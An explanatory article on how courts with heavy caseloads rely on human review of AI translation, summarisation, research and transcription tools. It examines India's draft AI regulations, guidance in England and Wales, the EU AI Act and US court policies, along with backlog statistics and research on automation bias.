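# Human review of AI tools in courts with heavy caseloads

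## Courts, caseloads and the people who check AI output

In human review of AI output, a judge or a member of court staff checks the software's work before the court relies on it. Courts now use AI to translate documents, search case law, summarise files and draft orders. Governments that introduce these tools usually promise that a person will check the results and that the judge will still make the decision. The check varies with the kind of output and with who does it, which is often someone other than the judge.

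### One case from filing to judgment

When a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill, the claim goes first to the registry, the office that receives documents and keeps the court's files. A registry officer checks the form and the fee, enters the parties' details in the case management system and gives the case a number. Software can do much of this work, including sorting filings by type, pulling out names and dates, and flagging missing pages. A small error at this stage, such as a wrong address, can mean that the homeowner never learns of the claim.

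The homeowner files a defence and attaches messages in another language. A court translator translates the messages into the court's language. Where the court uses machine translation, the software produces a first version and the translator corrects it against the original, a task translators call post-editing.

Someone then has to read the file before the hearing. In many courts, a law clerk or a research attorney does this. Law clerks are lawyers who work for one judge, often for only a year or two, while research attorneys are lawyers on the court's staff who prepare cases for its judges. The clerk or attorney writes a memo that sets out the facts, the disputed points and the law. AI research tools can look for precedents at this stage, and summarising tools can condense the file. A judge without such staff reads the file alone.

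At the hearing, speech-recognition software may transcribe what the witnesses say. The judge decides the case, and the judge or the clerk writes the judgment, perhaps starting from a draft that a tool has produced from the file or the judge's notes. The judge signs the judgment and the registry sends it out. Criminal courts may also use software that gives the judge a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date.

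The draft judgment a judge signs may rest on several machine outputs that other people checked earlier. A mistranslated date in the homeowner's messages can pass into the summary, then the memo, then the judgment. Each later reader has less reason to go back to the original.

### Terms

These programs are decision-support tools, meaning software whose output a judge or court officer uses to reach or prepare their own decision. A program that condenses the builder's file into two pages for the judge fits this definition, but a system that decided the amount owed and issued the order by itself would not. Most of the newer tools run on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in response to instructions. For example, a clerk might ask it to list the points on which two witness statements differ.

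A court has a human in the loop when the machine's output takes effect only after a person, the reviewer, has accepted, changed or rejected it. For example, a court might publish a machine-translated judgment on its website only after a translator has approved it. The definition requires the reviewer's approval but doesn't specify how much they must read before giving it.

A fabrication is content that the tool made up, often called a hallucination. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges, one judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the tool's version were fake. Tools can also fabricate facts. Another judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.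 An omission is something relevant in the source that the tool left out. For example, a summary of the builder's case might not mention the homeowner's claim to have paid half the bill in March.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. For example, a clerk might look up every precedent that an intern suggests but only a few of those that the research tool suggests. Over-reliance is the narrower case in which a reviewer accepts a wrong output on a point that he or she would have got right unaided. A clerk over-relies on the tool if he or she copies a wrong filing deadline from its chronology but would have worked out the correct date alone. One of the surveyed judges described a similar worry, that when editing other people's work the judge might miss a nuance that doing the work personally would have brought out. The judge thought this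 risk was greater with AI.

Catch rate and checking time describe how a review performs. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, so a translator who corrects eight of ten mistranslations has a catch rate of 80%. Checking time is how long the reviewer needs to establish whether an output is right. A tool saves a court time only to the extent that checking its output is quicker than doing the task unaided, and a court can always make checking quicker by accepting a lower catch rate.

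### Backlogs, and why they do not give minutes per case

Courts with long queues have an obvious reason to want to save time. India's law minister told the upper house of parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending (Pandey, 2026, *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*). District and subordinate courts held 49.8 million of these (Thyagarajan, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*). The Supreme Court and the High Courts together held 6,568,560 on 16 July (The Indian Express, 2026, *11.73 lakh court cases pending for over 20 years in India*; a lakh is 100,000).

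Other sources give different totals. Dar (2026), in *10,000 cases pending in SC for over 10 yrs*, took a figure of 50.3 million in August from the National Judicial Data Grid, the courts' public case database. Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, gave 58 million in November. The July figure is the safest to use because it comes from a minister's answer to parliament and the counts for each level of court add up to it. The total is clearly rising in any case. LatestLY's *Court Cases in India* (2026) lists the official figures for 31 December 2025 by level of court, and they add up to 54.1 million.

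The Crown Court in England and Wales, which tries the more serious criminal cases, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). It had 38,341 at the end of 2019 and 80,462 at the end of 2025, the latter revised from the 80,203 first published in the ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The number of open cases more than doubled even though the court completed more cases in 2025 (114,490) than in 2019 (97,373), because new cases arrived faster than the court completed them. The magistrates' courts, where nearly all criminal cases start, had another 380,230 open cases in June 2026.

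The ministry's open caseload does not measure how rushed a judge is. It counts the cases unfinished on one day, whereas the average time per case depends on how many hours judges work in a year and how many cases they complete in it. Two judges in courts with the same backlog of 10,000 cases could therefore have very different amounts of time for each case. If both work 1,600 hours a year, one who completes 400 cases has an average of four hours for each, while one who completes 4,000 has 24 minutes.

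In July 2026, India's High Courts had 80,660 cases that were more than 30 years old, by The Indian Express' count. A case that nobody lists for a hearing adds to the backlog every year but takes up almost none of a judge's day. The cause of the delay may be outside the judge's control. Dar reports that the minister's list of causes includes the supply of judges and court staff, the complexity of the facts, and the cooperation of lawyers and witnesses. Vacancies matter here, since 326 of the 1,122 High Court posts were empty in May 2026.

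Even a true average would combine very different kinds of cases. Half of the open cases in the magistrates' courts of England and Wales in September 2025 were Single Justice Procedure cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). In these, a single magistrate decides a minor charge on the papers, without a hearing. The Crown Court's 114,490 completed cases in 2025 included appeals and cases sent up only for sentence, as well as jury trials that can last for weeks. Only 44% of the 30,101 trials counted that year were "effective", meaning they went ahead as planned.

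Checking an AI output is also only one part of the work on a case, so minutes per case would not show how long each check takes. Measuring that requires timing reviewers at work, as in a controlled test in Los Angeles where reviews took about four minutes. The backlog figures do show that courts are under pressure to complete more cases, which gives them a motive to adopt AI tools and keep the checking short.

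### How far judges already use AI

The best evidence for the United States is a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a team based mainly at Northwestern University. They listed 1,738 active federal judges in the bankruptcy courts, the district courts (including magistrate judges) and the courts of appeals. They then randomly selected about 29% of the judges in each category, 502 in all, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Daniel Linna, a project leader, says in Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, this is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample.

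Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their work. Only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and the rest of the users were split evenly between "monthly" and "rarely". When asked what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who were counted in the 61.6%. The researchers suggest that these fifteen made an oversight or used AI so infrequently that it did not come to mind.

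Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Judges reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers. Research was again the most common purpose, at 39.8%, but these answers are second-hand, and a few judges said they did not know what their staff did.

The response rate was 22.3%, ranging from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom answered. The researchers put the margin of error at plus or minus 9 percentage points for a question on which the judges split evenly. That margin covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that judges who answer a survey about AI differ from those who ignore it. Of the 502 judges sampled, 390 did not answer. If none of them had ever used an AI tool, the share of users in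 the whole sample would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the stated margin. The survey also excluded state judges, who hear most American cases.

For the rest of the world, the usual source is a survey that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, ran in late 2023 and published in 2024. UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts (2024), released for consultation, report that 44% of the "judicial operators" surveyed had used AI tools for work, and that 9% worked for organisations that had issued guidelines or provided AI training. The method was looser than Northwestern's. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) explain in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* that UNESCO sent the questionnaire to its own network and received 563 replies from 96 countries, fewer than six per country on average.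 They give no response rate. The respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges and court staff, so the 44% is not a share of judges. Half of those who had used AI had done so once or about once a month. Daily users made up 11% of the sample, according to Diaz-Morales (2025), who cites the same survey in *AI and Gender in the Judicial System*.

People often leave out these qualifications when they repeat the numbers. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) writes that only 9% "have received any institutional training or guidance", although a person can work for an organisation that offers training and never attend it. About one in ten of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey had been offered AI training by their court administration but had not attended. Another 61% said that their court administration had offered no AI training or that they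 were not sure whether it had.

Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed 1,391 judges and court staff in Colombia at the start of a course on AI in early 2024. About a third already used AI for work. Most of these users relied on free versions, and searching for case law was among their main purposes. The respondents had volunteered for the course, so the share among their colleagues may well have been lower. Both this survey and UNESCO's predate most of the tools now on offer to courts.

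None of these surveys measured how long anyone spent checking an output or how many errors the checks found. In comments in the Northwestern survey, several judges said they require their clerks to verify every AI result independently, and one said they treat citing a fabricated case as grounds for dismissal. Another judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time, doubted that checking could keep up. That judge was unlikely to spot invented cases and quotations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyers pointed them out. Opposing lawyers normally can't check a summary or draft made inside the court, because the parties see only the final judgment. The usual assurance about these tools depends on whether a required check still finds errors when the reviewer has little time.

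## Government plans and rules that rely on human review

Funding plans, judicial guidance and legislation all present human review as a reason courts can use AI safely. Reviewers need time and training to review well, and a busy court may need extra staff. The court also has to measure the errors reviewers miss to know whether review works. India's Supreme Court has drafted a detailed code for the country's courts. England and Wales rely on guidance from the judiciary, the European Union regulates courts' AI tools through its general law on AI, and courts in the United States mostly set their own policies.

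### India's draft regulations

India pays for much of its court technology through e-Courts, a national programme to computerise the courts. In 2023 the cabinet approved the programme's third phase, with a budget of Rs 7,210 crore over four years (a crore is 10 million). The budget includes Rs 53.57 crore, about 0.7% of the total, for AI and similar technology. That is about 11 rupees for each of the 49.8 million cases pending in the district and subordinate courts. The allocation is for technology, so the courts would presumably need other money to pay translators or clerks to check the tools' output.

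The draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, which the Supreme Court of India's AI Committee published on 3 June 2026, would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, the lower courts and tribunals. Courts would have to "actively seek opportunities" to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delays or makes administration more efficient. Regulation 16 would also create a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. A court that refused or restricted a tool would have to give its reasons in writing, and a restriction could go no further than the court's concern required. The draft does not specify how a court would show that a tool reduces delays, including whether it should deduct the time staff spend checking the tool's output.

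The draft defines "human in the loop" as a process in which people must review, supervise and verify a tool's output and make the final decision, which is stricter than requiring only a person's approval. The everyday duty in regulation 8 is weaker. Users must take "reasonable care" to verify the accuracy of AI output before they use it, but the responsible officer may waive verification by recording reasons in writing. The regulation doesn't limit those reasons, so an officer could apparently cite a heavy caseload.

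The draft gives a broader exemption to tools that courts use only for administration. Once the secretariat of a court's AI committee has certified such a tool as reliable, staff would not need to verify its outputs one by one. The draft counts registering cases and issuing summonses as administration, so a program that copies addresses from claim forms could qualify. If that program got one address in 500 wrong, 200 of every 100,000 summonses would go to the wrong place, and no one would have had a duty to check them.

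The rules for adjudication and sentencing are firmer, and no authority can relax them. Judges must independently evaluate any AI output on these questions, and no court may base a decision on AI alone. The waiver in regulation 8 could still affect the material a judge sees. If an officer has waived the check on a summary of the file, the judge may evaluate the case carefully but start from a wrong fact.

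The permitted uses include case management, transcription, translation, legal research and summarising documents. The responsible court authority must approve these uses in writing, and nominated officers must supervise and verify the work. A nominated officer must review transcripts and certify that they are accurate, and a person must verify that translations are accurate and faithful to the original. Indian courts already use machine translation for large numbers of judgments, so checking translations alone could take up a lot of staff time.

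Research and summaries have no specific test of this kind, only the general duty to verify. An officer could compare every sentence of a summary with the page it came from and still miss an omission, because finding one means reading the pages the summary left out. It isn't clear whether the officer has to read those pages.

The nominated officers take responsibility for the tools they supervise and may accept, change or reject any output. The draft sets no minimum time for checking and no limit on how many outputs one officer has to verify. A committee on infrastructure and finance would oversee AI budgets. These could presumably include money for more staff, but the draft doesn't require it.

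The draft covers training more fully than any other part of the reviewer's work. It requires regular training for judges, advocates and court staff who have to use AI, including on how to identify bias, hallucinations and technical errors. Each court's AI committee must review the training at least every two years.

The draft bans some uses of AI outright instead of relying on human review. Regulation 20 bans risk scores for any purpose, including estimates of whether a person will flee or reoffend. It also bans tools that judge a witness's credibility or predict how a party will behave, and opaque tools wherever they may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. A judge could in principle treat a risk score as advice, so the ban suggests that the drafters considered some tools unsuitable even when a judge makes the decision.

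Regulation 8 also makes officers solely accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI. They can't avoid accountability for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision" by pointing to the tool's output, its opacity or a hallucination. India's Supreme Court has already taken a similar position, calling a trial court's reliance on invented precedents misconduct and not merely an error in decision-making, according to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*, a law firm's commentary on the draft.

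Each court would keep a register of its approved AI systems, with their purposes, suppliers, audits and recorded incidents. The secretariats would also keep databases of AI incidents, including wrong outputs that cause harm or a substantial risk of it. The officer supervising a tool must immediately report any error that could have legal consequences, and the secretariat must share what it learns with other High Courts.

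The database would help courts learn from known errors, but it can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. If a tool makes 100 mistakes in a year and reviewers find 60, the database can contain only those 60 and any that a party or an appeal court discovers later. To estimate how many were missed, the court would have to recheck a sample of outputs that reviewers had approved, which the draft doesn't require. An officer who finds an error late may also be accountable for having missed it, and so have a reason not to report it.

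Courts may test a tool in an isolated environment before they adopt it, and they must audit every tool at least once a year. The testing covers accuracy, reliability and fairness, among other things. Testing the tool alone would not show how many of its errors a court officer catches on a normal working day.

The parties might notice some errors that court staff miss, but only if they know that the court used an AI tool. Courts would have to tell them when AI "materially assists" with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect the proceedings. Litigants will therefore not hear about every use, as two researchers at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, explain in The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. Regulation 43 also contains a broader duty, which would require courts to use a set form to declare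 any AI use that they initiate. Neither duty would entitle parties to see the summary or research that the tool produced, and they cannot check it for errors without seeing it.

The draft's complaint procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses. A litigant who loses because an officer missed an error in a permitted translation would need an ordinary appeal or some other existing remedy.

### The status of the draft and the High Courts' own rules

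The Supreme Court asked for comments on its draft AI regulations by 20 June 2026, then extended the deadline to 15 July. An association of advocates who practise before the court urged caution in its response, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The regulations were apparently not final by late November, when an article on AI in India's courts in the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft.

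The Chief Justice of India would choose when a final text takes effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose when it takes effect in that court and those below it. Chief justices could also relax most provisions for a particular court or tool, but they could not relax the prohibitions or violate the draft's general principles.

In the meantime, some High Courts have their own rules. The Gujarat High Court bans the use of AI to draft judgments. The Supreme Court's draft lists this use as neither permitted nor prohibited, and it lets a court approve an unlisted use if the court records its reasons. A High Court could therefore approve a tool that writes the first version of a judgment, as long as the judge makes the decision. Gujarat's ban means that no judge has to check an AI-written judgment, but the court also loses any time the tool would have saved.

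Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court, which adopted an AI policy in 2025, requires courts across the state to use an AI tool for recording witness statements. According to Mondaq, Kerala also prohibits generative AI in drafting judgments and requires a person to countersign every AI output. Mondaq describes Gujarat's 2025 directions as focused on efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on drafting, so its commentary may not be a reliable guide to the state rules.

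An auditor can easily check whether an output has a countersignature. But signing takes only a few seconds, and the signature doesn't show how much the person read.

### England and Wales

In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would develop and test AI legal assistants for the Crown Court. In its press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the ministry presents them as a way to cut delays, alongside another tool that would help judges decide when to list trials. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the assistants would summarise documents, research precedents and help manage case files, and that ministers believe the technology could save thousands of hours of preparation.

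Saving thousands of hours a year may save little time per case in the Crown Court. The court completed 114,490 cases in 2025, so a saving of 5,000 hours a year, for example, would be about two and a half minutes per case. Three extra minutes of checking on each case would cancel it out. The savings were also a forecast. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* noted that the technology was "yet to be developed" when ministers announced it.

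The ministry said it would first try the assistants in "highly controlled environments" with clear standards for safe and ethical use, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. It also stressed that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making. That assurance depends on what counts as a role, because a summary that leaves out a defence witness can influence the judge's decision.

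LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts* reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called on the government to publish the results of its evaluations. The society's chief executive said that technology could not replace funding and more court staff. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association welcomed AI for routine tasks but said that judges, lawyers and investigators needed to understand its limitations. To show whether the assistants were safe, an evaluation would have to count the errors that judges and staff missed as well as the hours saved.

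The ministry has given a more precise estimate for a transcription tool, though not one that judges use. Bicer (2026), in *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog*, reported that a tool for recording probation officers' conversations with offenders could save 18,750 calendar days a year. Immigration and asylum tribunals are trying a similar system. The estimate doesn't measure accuracy, and a mistake in an asylum seeker's testimony could matter more than one in a probation officer's notes.

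Senior judges have supported the move towards AI. The Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice, expects AI to deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost, according to an extract in Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales, described AI as "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", the Law Gazette reported. Her comparison fits scheduling hearings better than summarising evidence, because judges decide which facts matter partly by reading the file.

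HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. HMCTS (2026) promises training and guidance for staff and states that human judgment "stays central". When a member of the House of Lords asked what safeguards existed, the minister replied that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and had issued guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). Leaving safeguards to the judiciary protects judges from government instructions on how to decide cases. It also means that the judges who write the rules for checking AI output depend on the government to fund staff who could help with the checking.

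The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) applies to judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. They must check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, must always read the underlying documents, and should discuss AI use with their staff. Judges generally don't have to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that AI was involved.

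The duty to read the underlying documents is one of the clearest checking rules in any jurisdiction, but it limits how much time a summary can save. Suppose a judge needs four hours to read a 200-page file. A five-page summary can help the judge find a passage or remember it while writing, but skipping pages would save the most time, and the guidance doesn't allow it.

The guidance describes AI as potentially useful for summarising, provided that users make sure the summary is accurate, but doesn't recommend it for legal research or analysis. The ministry's plan for the Crown Court includes legal research. The plan and the guidance may be compatible, because much of the guidance concerns public chatbots that don't draw on authoritative legal databases, and a purpose-built assistant could do so. Judges would still need to check its results against an authoritative source.

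The guidance explains how to report the accidental disclosure of confidential information to a chatbot, but not how to report an AI error in a summary or draft. The judiciary therefore could not use such error reports to learn which mistakes its members miss. The guidance also doesn't set aside any time for checking AI output.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. In it, the judiciary describes its approach as "cautious but positive" and promises strict safeguards and robust testing. The 2025 guidance is for individual users, while the statement guides the senior judiciary in working with HMCTS and the ministry on pilots, training and governance. These bodies could arrange for a pilot to measure the performance of the human reviewers as well as the tool.

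English judges will also have to keep checking what lawyers file. In November 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended no new duty for lawyers to declare that they used AI in their written arguments. Instead, each document should name a legal professional who takes responsibility for it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The council also recommended that professional human translators continue to certify translations, including those made with AI. Judges would know who is responsible for an invented case, but would have no label showing which arguments need closer checking.

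### European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes as high-risk the tools that help judges research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It excludes from this category tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

Article 6 exempts some tools on the list from the high-risk duties. To be exempt, a tool must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and must meet one of four conditions. One condition is that the tool performs only a preparatory task, and the Act's explanatory recitals give indexing, searching and translating initial documents as examples. A listed tool that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

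The exemption is difficult to apply in court, where preparation can affect the result. In the builder's case, the software that translated the homeowner's messages could decide who wins if it mistranslated the date of a payment, even though translation might seem merely preparatory. A summarising tool is harder to classify, because it prepares the file and also selects which facts the judge sees first. The supplier makes the initial assessment and must document it if it concludes that the tool is not high-risk.

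Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is at most a first step, because a judge who knows about this bias can still accept a wrong date at the end of a long day.

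Article 26 requires the court, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A court could read "support" to include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time. Suppliers must state how accurate their systems are, but the Act doesn't explicitly require courts to measure how many of the systems' errors their judges catch.

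These duties fit a bank better than a court. A bank can appoint one employee to oversee the lending software that others use. In a court, the judge who uses a research tool usually also has to decide whether its answer is sound. The judge has already read the answer before checking it, and may have begun to base a decision on it.

Judicial independence limits how closely a court administrator can examine the way a judge reached a decision. An administrator could test the tool on old cases or check a sample of citations after judgment. But only the judge can reject a legal interpretation produced by the tool in a live case, so the judge who relies on the tool must also do part of the oversight.

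The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI tools in courts from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a court's obligation to check such a tool comes mainly from national law and its own policies.

### United States

In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, circulated interim guidance on AI for federal judges. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance that October in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had been asking about two federal judges' withdrawn rulings. The guidance allows courts to use and experiment with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to it. Users should review and independently verify all AI output. Both users and the people who approve the use of AI remain accountable for the work.

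Independent verification takes a lot of work if courts interpret it literally. To verify a research memo, a law clerk would have to look up every case, read enough of it to see whether it supports the point, and search for important cases that the tool missed. Guidance can't give the clerk more time for this work. The Northwestern survey suggests that training is also uneven.

The guidance also encourages courts to adopt local policies, so practice can differ between them. A wider national effort to write AI rules has struggled. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, November 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project, partly because of concerns about the burden on litigators.

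In July 2025 California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted Rule 10.430, a binding rule on generative AI. Courts that allow generative AI had to adopt a policy on it by December 2025. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify that AI-generated material is accurate and to correct any errors. The rule applies to court staff, and to judges only in work other than deciding cases.

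California has a separate standard for judges' work on cases. Its advice is similar, but judges only should follow it, not must, so a court clerk has a firmer duty to verify an AI-assisted memo than the judge who relies on it. Judges are still bound by the ordinary rules of judicial conduct, so they remain responsible for what they sign.

The California rule also requires courts to label material for the public that consists entirely of generative AI output. If an employee rewrites one paragraph of an AI-written notice, the notice no longer meets that condition, even if nobody checked the rest.

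A California bill, SB 574, would require lawyers to verify AI-generated material and would stop arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside the courts, from delegating their decisions to generative AI. The state Senate passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. The bill would give judges no new duty to check their own AI tools, but it could reduce the number of invented cases in the documents they receive.

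New York's court system adopted an interim AI policy in October 2025 that covers judges and nonjudicial staff (Getman, 2025, *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use*). The policy limits them to approved AI products and requires training. Training prepares reviewers better than only telling them to verify AI output, but it doesn't give a clerk more time to review each memo.

### Responsibility without the capacity to check

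These rules are usually clearer about who is responsible for an error than about how that person should find it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found evidence suggesting that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to justify faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use.

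In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator overseeing an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

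India's nominated officers could end up in this position. Suppose an officer has to certify 40 transcripts a day and needs 30 minutes to check each one against the recording, which adds up to 20 hours of work. The officer can either certify transcripts without fully checking them or let the queue grow, which a court that adopted the tool to reduce delays will not want. If a wrong transcript later harms someone, the officer who certified it has taken responsibility for it, although the person who set the workload made the mistake likely. The draft requires courts to document lines of accountability for each tool, and these might lead back to that person, but the draft doesn't require them to.

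Defenders of the rules can reply that a court needs a named, accountable judge, however many of the AI's errors the judge catches. A judgment binds the parties because a person with legal authority made it. The parties are entitled to know who that person is and to challenge the judge's reasons on appeal, and the judge can face discipline for misconduct. Software can't hold judicial office or answer for a decision in these ways. Long before AI, judges signed judgments that their clerks had helped write, and they were responsible even for clerks' mistakes they hadn't noticed.

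The reply is a convincing argument for keeping the judge responsible, but it doesn't show that the judge will find the errors. A judge can have full legal authority, give clear reasons and accept responsibility for a judgment that still rests on a mistranslated date. An appeal may correct the mistake, but only if a party notices it and can afford to appeal. The defenders could plausibly add that responsibility makes judges more careful, but how much more careful depends partly on the time they have.

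Green's critique therefore applies most strongly to treating the judge's responsibility as evidence that a tool is safe. He proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then obtain democratic approval. India's draft partly meets this proposal by requiring a court authority to have an assessment of a tool's risks, including hallucination, and of the mechanisms for human review before approving it. But the assessment can describe a review mechanism without evidence that it catches errors, and the presumption in favour of adoption puts pressure on a court that wants to wait for that evidence.

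## Machine translation and transcription

Judges can check an AI summary by reading the file, but a judge who doesn't read Tamil must rely on someone who reads both languages, such as a court translator or a bilingual registry officer, to check a translation from Tamil. If that person misses an error, the judge is unlikely to find it by reading the translation more carefully. Transcripts are easier to check because anyone who understands the speaker can compare the text with the recording, but listening to the full recording takes about as long as the hearing did.

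### From the original to the judge

Suppose one of the homeowner's messages to the builder's foreman means "I gave your boss half in March", but the software translates it as "I will give your boss half in March". The sentence is grammatical and fits the dispute, so a clerk who reads only the translation has no reason to doubt it.

The court translator who post-edits the message can catch the mistake by comparing the translation with the original. The translator or another officer then certifies the translation. An officer who can't read the original can still count the pages and check that names, dates and amounts match, but these checks won't reveal a verb in the wrong tense.

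The mistake is harder to find once the translation reaches the judge and the parties. The builder can't read the original, and the homeowner may not be able to read the translation, so perhaps neither can compare the two. A bilingual lawyer could spot the mistake, and the judge might suspect it if a bank statement showed a payment in March. Otherwise, the translator was probably the last person who could have found it.

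In transcription, software turns the recording into text, an employee may correct the text against the audio, and an officer may certify it. The judge, the lawyers and the witness heard the testimony, so they may notice a wrong word if they read the transcript soon afterwards. An appeal judge who reads it a year later has to check the recording to find the same error.

If a witness speaks another language, the court may use both tools, first transcribing the testimony and then translating the transcript. A translator who works only from the transcript will carry any transcription errors into the translation.

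### Finished judgments and evidence

An error in translated evidence can change the judge's decision. An error in the translation of a finished judgment comes too late to do that, but it can mislead the losing party about what the court ordered or whether to appeal.

When the Delhi High Court began to publish Hindi translations of its judgments, the translations carried a disclaimer, Bar and Bench reported. It said that litigants could use them only to understand the judgment in their own language, and that the English version was authentic for all practical and official purposes. A wrong word in the Hindi therefore can't alter what the court ordered. But a litigant who reads only Hindi can't tell when the two versions differ, so the disclaimer is less useful to them.

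In criminal appeals to India's Supreme Court, the police reports, charge sheets and lower-court judgments are often in a regional language. The Court doesn't list these appeals for hearing until someone has translated the documents into English, according to ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*. Registry officials said delays in legal aid appeals had prompted them to develop AI translation tools. Faster translation could help a prisoner waiting for an appeal. But the judges rely on these translations to decide the case, so a disclaimer that the original prevails would not help a judge who can't read the original.

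The Supreme Court of India still pays people to translate documents. Its *Revision of translation rates payable to empanelled Advocates/Translators* (2026), a circular from the court's translation cell, set a flat rate of Rs 200 for every 200 words translated into English. The circular doesn't mention machine translation.

Human translations can be poor too. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* described a civil appeal in which the English version of the trial court's judgment did not convey the original's meaning. Bar and Bench reported an older case in which the Court ordered a litigant to pay Rs 25,000 for filing a faulty translation of a Hindi order. The judges said they had struggled for an hour to understand it. Neither report attributes the translation to AI.

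The judges noticed these translations because the writing was poor. Current translation software usually produces fluent text, even when it gets the meaning wrong. A court that replaced a human translator who wrote poorly with such software might receive fewer complaints from judges without receiving more accurate translations.

Courts also translate documents for defendants. Justice Gautam Patel of the Bombay High Court said that an accused person may know neither English nor Hindi and needs the case papers in a language he or she understands. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2025) reports that, in his experience, the existing system falls short. A mistranslated charge sheet could lead a defendant to answer the wrong allegation, and the judge, reading the original, might never learn why the answer made no sense.

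### SUVAS and the people who vet its translations

India's largest court translation project uses the Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software, or SUVAS, to translate the Supreme Court's English judgments into Indian languages. The Court launched it in November 2019 with nine languages, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023* (2023). The Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in Legal System* (2025) lists 18 languages into which the Court was translating judgments with AI by August 2025. They include Hindi and Bengali, but also Garo, Khasi and Santali, for which the Court probably has far fewer lawyers who can review the translations.

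Early in the project, registry officials told ThePrint that they were aiming for at least 90% accuracy and that people would handle the remaining 10%. The human share of the work is larger than that suggests, because if one sentence in ten is wrong, the reviewer has to compare all ten with the original to find it.

The officials also said that the Court didn't want to publish translations with a disclaimer, because it wanted them to be authentic before release. The Court later adopted a disclaimer that, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, relieves it of responsibility for mistakes.

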